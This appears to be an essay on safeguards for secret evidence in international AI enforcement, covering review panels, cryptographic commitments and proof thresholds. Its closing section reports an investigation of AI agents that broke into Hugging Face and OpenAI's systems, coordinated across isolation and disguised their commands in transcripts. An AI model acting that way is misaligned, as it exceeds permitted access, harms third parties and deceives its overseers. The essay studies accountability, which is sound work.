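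A reviewer's approval rate depends on three unknowns: what share of the proposed actions are justified, how often she approves those, and how often she approves the others. Because all three cannot be worked out from one percentage, no one could tell from the surveillance court's very high approval rate alone whether the court was too deferential.

A reviewer's approval rate can rise when she becomes stricter, because officials who expect her to refuse weak requests may stop sending them, and she then approves nearly everything that remains. A captured reviewer could refuse a few unimportant requests each year to look independent. To estimate how many of a reviewer's approvals were unjustified, someone else would have to examine a random sample of the actions she approved.

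## What safeguards could be built around secret evidence in AI enforcement?

An auditor who re-examines a sample of past approvals needs each file exactly as the reviewer saw it. The company under a halt order more urgently needs to answer the accusation before its training run loses its value. The procedure below uses the order against the data centre to illustrate how an enforcer might meet both needs. No treaty contains this procedure, and its deadlines are round numbers.

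### The halt order from day 0 to day 90

In this version of the case, the informant's report of undeclared hardware reaches the enforcer through a national intelligence service. A panel of five cleared reviewers will judge the order. The United States named two, China named two, and those four chose a chair from a third country.

| Deadline | What happens | Who can read the file | What others learn | Who can end the order |
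|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The enforcer halts the run and seals its evidence | The enforcer and the service that supplied the report | Everyone can read the rule, the order and the commitment | The enforcer |
| Hour 72 | The panel gives its first ruling | The panel as well | Everyone can read the legal reasoning | The enforcer or a panel majority |
| Day 7 | The company receives a gist | Nobody new | The company learns the specific allegation | The enforcer or a panel majority |
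| Day 30 | The panel holds a contested closed hearing | The company's special advocate as well | Everyone can read the legal reasoning | The enforcer; otherwise it ends unless a panel majority keeps it |
| Day 90 | The order lapses or the panel renews it | Nobody new | Everyone learns the outcome and the legal reasoning | The enforcer; otherwise it ends unless a panel majority renews it |

The order published on day 0 names the site, the rule and what the company must do to resume. The company saves its partly trained model so that it can later continue training from the same point. The enforcer also publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that can be used later to check whether anyone has altered the evidence. Outsiders know from the start that a sealed file exists, which makes it a shallow secret in Pozen's terms.

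For the first 72 hours, the panel hears only from the enforcer. It reads the informant's original report, not a summary, and can send inspectors to the site. If the vote is tied because the chair is absent, the pause temporarily stays in place.

By day 7 the company receives a gist: "An informant says that hall 3 contains training hardware you did not declare." The company can answer with its power and network logs. If the enforcer refuses to be this specific, it must drop the evidence or lift the order. The special advocate does not open the file for another two weeks, so until then she can discuss the gist freely with the company's engineers.

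At the hearing she argues against the enforcer's lawyers while the company waits outside. The panel can end the order, keep it, or let the run resume under monitoring. The enforcer may withdraw the order at any time, but the company can still ask for a ruling, so the enforcer could not keep weak evidence from being judged by withdrawing the night before the hearing. If the panel has not ruled or is deadlocked after day 30, the company prevails. Similarly, UN sanctions end after the Ombudsperson recommends lifting them, unless the whole committee votes to keep them.

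The panel would publish its legal reasoning with each ruling, including the standard of proof and the kinds of evidence that can meet it. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2019) writes that public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuses of authority. In its first ruling, the panel would also set a date for releasing the facts, perhaps two years later. American officials missed the legal deadline for publishing the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion, so an independent archive would hold a copy of the file and release it on the set date. Only the panel could delay the release of a passage, and it would have to set a new date.

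The state that supplied the report would have to accept these terms before the enforcer could use it. Some states would refuse, and the enforcer could then act only if it had other evidence.

### What the commitment proves

To make the commitment, the enforcer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and if the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same string. When the archive releases the file, anyone can run it through the function and compare the result with the string published on day 0.

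The enforcer adds a long random value to the file before hashing it, to stop the company from testing guesses. Suppose the file contained only "Hall 3, according to" followed by a name, and any of 400 employees could have been the informant. Without the random value, the company could hash all 400 versions and see which one matched. With it, there are too many possibilities to try. The enforcer keeps the value secret but deposits a copy with the archive, which publishes it with the file.

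*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public ledger designed for American courts, which often seal orders for people's email and other data. It responds to Judge Stephen Smith's complaint that courts forget their sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. A judge would post a cryptographic commitment to each order and the date its seal expires on the ledger, which nobody can edit. Members of the public could then see that a seal had expired and ask for the document.

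The agency requesting the data would also post a zero-knowledge argument, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The argument would prove that the request matched a judge's order. This would make it harder to forge an order, as a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 was accused of doing. The prosecutor allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

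Goldwasser and Park (2017) extend the idea to secret laws, with a method for proving that hidden records comply with hidden rules. A simpler commitment could help with the list of prohibited research methods. If the enforcer published one commitment to the list, and gave each laboratory the list and the random value used to create it, every laboratory could check that it had received the same list as its competitors. This would not show that the list was sensible or lawful.

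A cryptographic commitment prevents an official from passing off a different document as the original, but the official can still refuse to publish anything, so the archive needs its own copy. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* overstates the guarantee when it describes a commitment as an "iron-clad promise" to publish later.

A commitment also cannot show that the original document was true or complete, since a forged report produces a valid hash too. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology alone can ensure that a log matches real events, and that an agency and a company working together could record a consistent set of lies.

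Cryptography cannot establish that a secret declaration is correct and complete, so inspectors have to check it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that North Korea first commit to a full declaration, then reveal the sensitive parts in stages. Inspectors would test whether the declaration was correct and complete as negotiations progressed. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose giving each warhead a cryptographic "passport" that keeps its details confidential.

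A data-centre company could use the same method to defend itself. If it committed every month to an inventory of its chips and their uses, it could answer the gist by opening the entry for hall 3. The panel would know that the company wrote the entry before the accusation, but inspectors would still have to check it against the machines.

### Four ways to abuse the procedure

**Fabricated evidence.** Suppose an intelligence officer invents the informant. The commitment would expose a document added to the file after day 0, but not a forgery made earlier, and it might even lend that forgery some authority. The inspection is more useful, because anyone who visits hall 3 can see what the machines are doing. The special advocate might also notice that the report describes a door that isn't there. The procedure would probably miss an invented claim about something inspectors cannot see, such as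 what six researchers discussed in a private meeting.

The enforcer might leave evidence that favours the company out of the file, such as an earlier report in which the informant named a different building. The commitment would then preserve a misleading file. The enforcer's lawyers should have to certify that they have included everything favourable to the company, and independent auditors should be able to search the enforcer's records for omissions. A whistleblower might also notice what is missing when the archive publishes the file. But if the earlier report never left the national intelligence service, the auditors have no right to look for it, and the enforcer may not know it exists.

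**A stacked panel.** Fixed terms, appointments by rival governments and audits of past rulings would make the panel harder to control. The enforcer should not choose which rulings the auditors examine. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could use public random numbers to choose which missile silos to show empty. Auditors could choose cases the same way, and the treaty could require each panel to be drawn at random from a larger pool. These measures help less when the appointing governments agree. For example, the United States and China might disagree about each other's laboratories but both want to stop an Indian one.

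The enforcer might ignore the panel's ruling and keep a data centre's power off after the panel has ended the order. Some writers have proposed "smart treaties", agreements in computer code that would impose penalties automatically. *Smart treaties* (2025) finds that automatic enforcement is hardly possible, that such a treaty would still need a trusted third party as arbitrator, and that ordinary money in escrow is more practical than the cryptocurrency these treaties would require. The enforcer could therefore deposit compensation with a bank, which would pay the company for each day that the enforcer defied the panel. The public would also know that the order had no legal force, but a powerful state might still pay the money and keep the data centre shut.

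### Outsiders the enforcer depends on

The enforcer would find it harder to ignore a ruling if it needed other people to carry out its orders. For example, a cloud provider could restore the company's service, or the local police could refuse to guard the door.

Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, argues that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies check secret American national security conduct on the public's behalf, as congressional committees, courts and leakers do. These outsiders see some secrets, and the executive needs their data, territory or cooperation, so they can question its evidence in private and decline to help.

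She gives several examples involving allies. The National Security Agency shared intelligence with other governments about the risks of using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in mobile networks, but in 2019 Britain and Germany were not convinced that a ban was justified. Britain would share intelligence in Iraq only if the Americans gave assurances that they would treat detainees humanely. Germany refused to supply intelligence that would let the United States use lethal force against German citizens.

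Companies have commercial reasons to challenge secret evidence. A cybersecurity firm that acts on bad intelligence fails its customers, and a cloud provider may expect its secret cooperation to leak. A provider might therefore ask the enforcer how it knows that a customer's machines are training a model before switching that customer off.

Deeks recognises that these checks are unpredictable. The executive decides what to share, and outsiders lose influence once it no longer needs their help. A company may keep quiet to protect a government contract, and an ally may let a false accusation stand because it dislikes the person accused. She still thinks the pressures for accuracy will usually prevail. That is less certain for an AI enforcer, since some cloud providers develop their own models and would gain from a competitor's shutdown. Such outsiders could usefully supplement the panel, but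 they would be a poor substitute for it.

### Reviewers named by rival states

Allies often hesitate to challenge the United States because they might lose access to its intelligence, but rivals have less to lose. If an American agency accuses a Chinese laboratory, the reviewers China named have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Reviewers chosen by different governments are also less likely to be captured together, which makes a second or third approval worth having. But a reviewer with a strong reason to find mistakes may also claim to have found one when the evidence is sound.

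The obvious danger is that a Chinese reviewer might pass Beijing details that reveal who the informant is. Deeks knew of no high-profile leaks by the outsiders she studied, but those outsiders were American companies, local officials and allies, so her evidence is of little use for judging reviewers whose governments spy on each other.

The enforcer could reduce the risk by making reviewers read the file together in a secure room, without phones or copies. It could also split the file into parts and make a separate commitment to each, so that every reviewer saw the allegation but only the chair saw the informant's name. The other four would then depend on the chair to judge whether the informant was reliable. If the supplying state could exclude particular reviewers, it would probably exclude the most sceptical ones.

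An intelligence service may reject all of these safeguards. Its report could then be used only to prompt an inspection, and the panel would rule on what the inspectors found.

Deadlock is easier to plan for, but every rule for breaking a tie favours someone. If a tied vote ends an order, each power can protect its own companies, and if it preserves the order, each can keep the other's companies closed. A neutral chair can break ties, but the two governments may fail to agree on one, and if they do agree, both will concentrate on influencing the chair.

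In the illustrated procedure, the effect of a tied vote changes over time. Until the hearing, a tie keeps the run paused, because a short pause does limited damage and a dangerous run could cause harm before the hearing takes place. From day 30, a tie ends the order. A government that wanted to protect a guilty laboratory could exploit this by having its reviewers vote against every renewal while the chair's seat was empty. The treaty would therefore need to provide for a substitute chair, already vetted and ready to serve.

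### More proof for remedies that are harder to reverse

The panel should also demand stronger evidence as the order lasts longer or does more permanent damage. A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the company is breaking the rule, *C* the cost of acting if it is innocent, and *H* the harm that acting would prevent if it is guilty. Acting is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

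*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

The figures below are invented and use arbitrary units. For each remedy, *H* is the additional harm it prevents compared with the milder remedy above it.

| Remedy | *C* | *H* | Required probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run until day 30 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Keep it halted after day 30 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Destroy the chips | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Seizure or demolition requires a higher probability of guilt than a pause does, because it harms an innocent company much more. Also, once a guilty company has stopped training, destroying its chips prevents only whatever harm it might do by starting again.

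On these numbers, one plausible informant could justify the pause but not the demolition. The MIRI draft treaty does not define "credible" evidence, so this distinction is unclear in the text.

People who believe that a single training run could kill everyone will object to the small values of *H*. If *H* were a million, the threshold for destroying the chips would fall below 0.004%, and a rumour would be enough to meet it. The objection is weaker if the pause is working, because destroying the chips then adds little protection, and stronger if the company's government has refused to let anyone stop the run, because a strike might then prevent the whole disaster. Since an official could justify almost anything by choosing a large enough *H*, states should agree on the required probabilities in the treaty. They would still have to decide in advance how to treat a government that refuses to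 cooperate.

Repeated renewals can also make a pause irreversible. After four 90-day renewals, the company's customers and engineers may have left, even though its saved model is intact. The standard for renewal should therefore rise each time, and compensation for wrongful orders would make early mistakes easier to undo.

### When an AI system produces the evidence

The sealed file may contain an AI system's estimate rather than an informant's report. The system might have analysed the data centre's electricity use and estimated an 87% chance that hall 3 was being used to train a model. The panel could read every page of the file without learning how the system reached that number.

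In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks examines a similar problem in American national security agencies' use of AI. The agencies' work is secret and the systems' reasoning is opaque, so even people with access to the secrets may be unable to explain a decision. Patel (2025) summarises her proposals in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Congress would pass a law restricting high-risk uses and banning AI from nuclear command and control. Agencies would report to Congress on these systems, as they do on covert action, and notify it of certain decisions made with them. Deeks would also create a joint congressional committee on AI and an expert board with access to classified material, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. She wants agencies to explain publicly why they use AI and how they keep it lawful.

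Patel, who works at the Brennan Center, supports more reporting but doubts that adapting the existing rules will be easy. Officials can notify Congress of a particular covert operation, whereas an AI system may run constantly and produce thousands of results. Legislators may also lack the expertise to evaluate what they receive. She is sceptical that technology companies will restrain the agencies, since many of them are urging the government to adopt more AI.

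Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask about a system's training data and error rates when the government relies on it. Patel is less sure, and suggests that Congress require the government to disclose them. An enforcer's treaty could also require this disclosure. The panel would need to know how often ordinary customer traffic had been misclassified as training, and the panel's technical staff should be able to test the system on data centres whose activity they already know. If the system wrongly flagged 30 of 100 innocent sites, the 87% would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

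### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

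The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but not take it directly from OpenAI's systems, and they had no access to the main model involved.

OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts for the first two visits. It supplied a much larger set after the investigators pointed out the gaps. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated from the results that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If auditors had access to the supplying agency's log, they could test an enforcer's file for missing evidence in a similar way, by choosing reports from the log at random and checking whether the relevant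 ones had reached the panel.

Even the nearly complete record contained false entries. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, mostly in small and obvious experiments. Those transcripts would still have passed a hash check. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

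OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted fuller inquiries to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

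OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. They stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

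A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter was right about who held the power, but the investigators still published an embarrassing account of a serious failure within about six weeks of the attack, faster than any of the surveillance court rulings described above became public.

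This was easier because the secrets were protected by contract rather than classified. OpenAI owned most of them and could agree to release them, whereas an enforcer might need permission from the state that supplied its intelligence. The investigators could have rejected OpenAI's terms and told the public why. Breaking a confidentiality agreement usually risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access, but people can go to prison for revealing classified information. Courts and legislatures can often force a company to produce confidential records, but they tend to defer when a government says disclosure would endanger national security.

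The METR model would therefore suit a dispute over a company's own chip logs or training methods better than one over an informant's report. Its redaction statement could work in both kinds of dispute. A treaty could entitle each panel member to say publicly whether the enforcer had removed anything important from a ruling, without revealing what it was. OpenAI granted a similar right voluntarily, but an enforcer might not.
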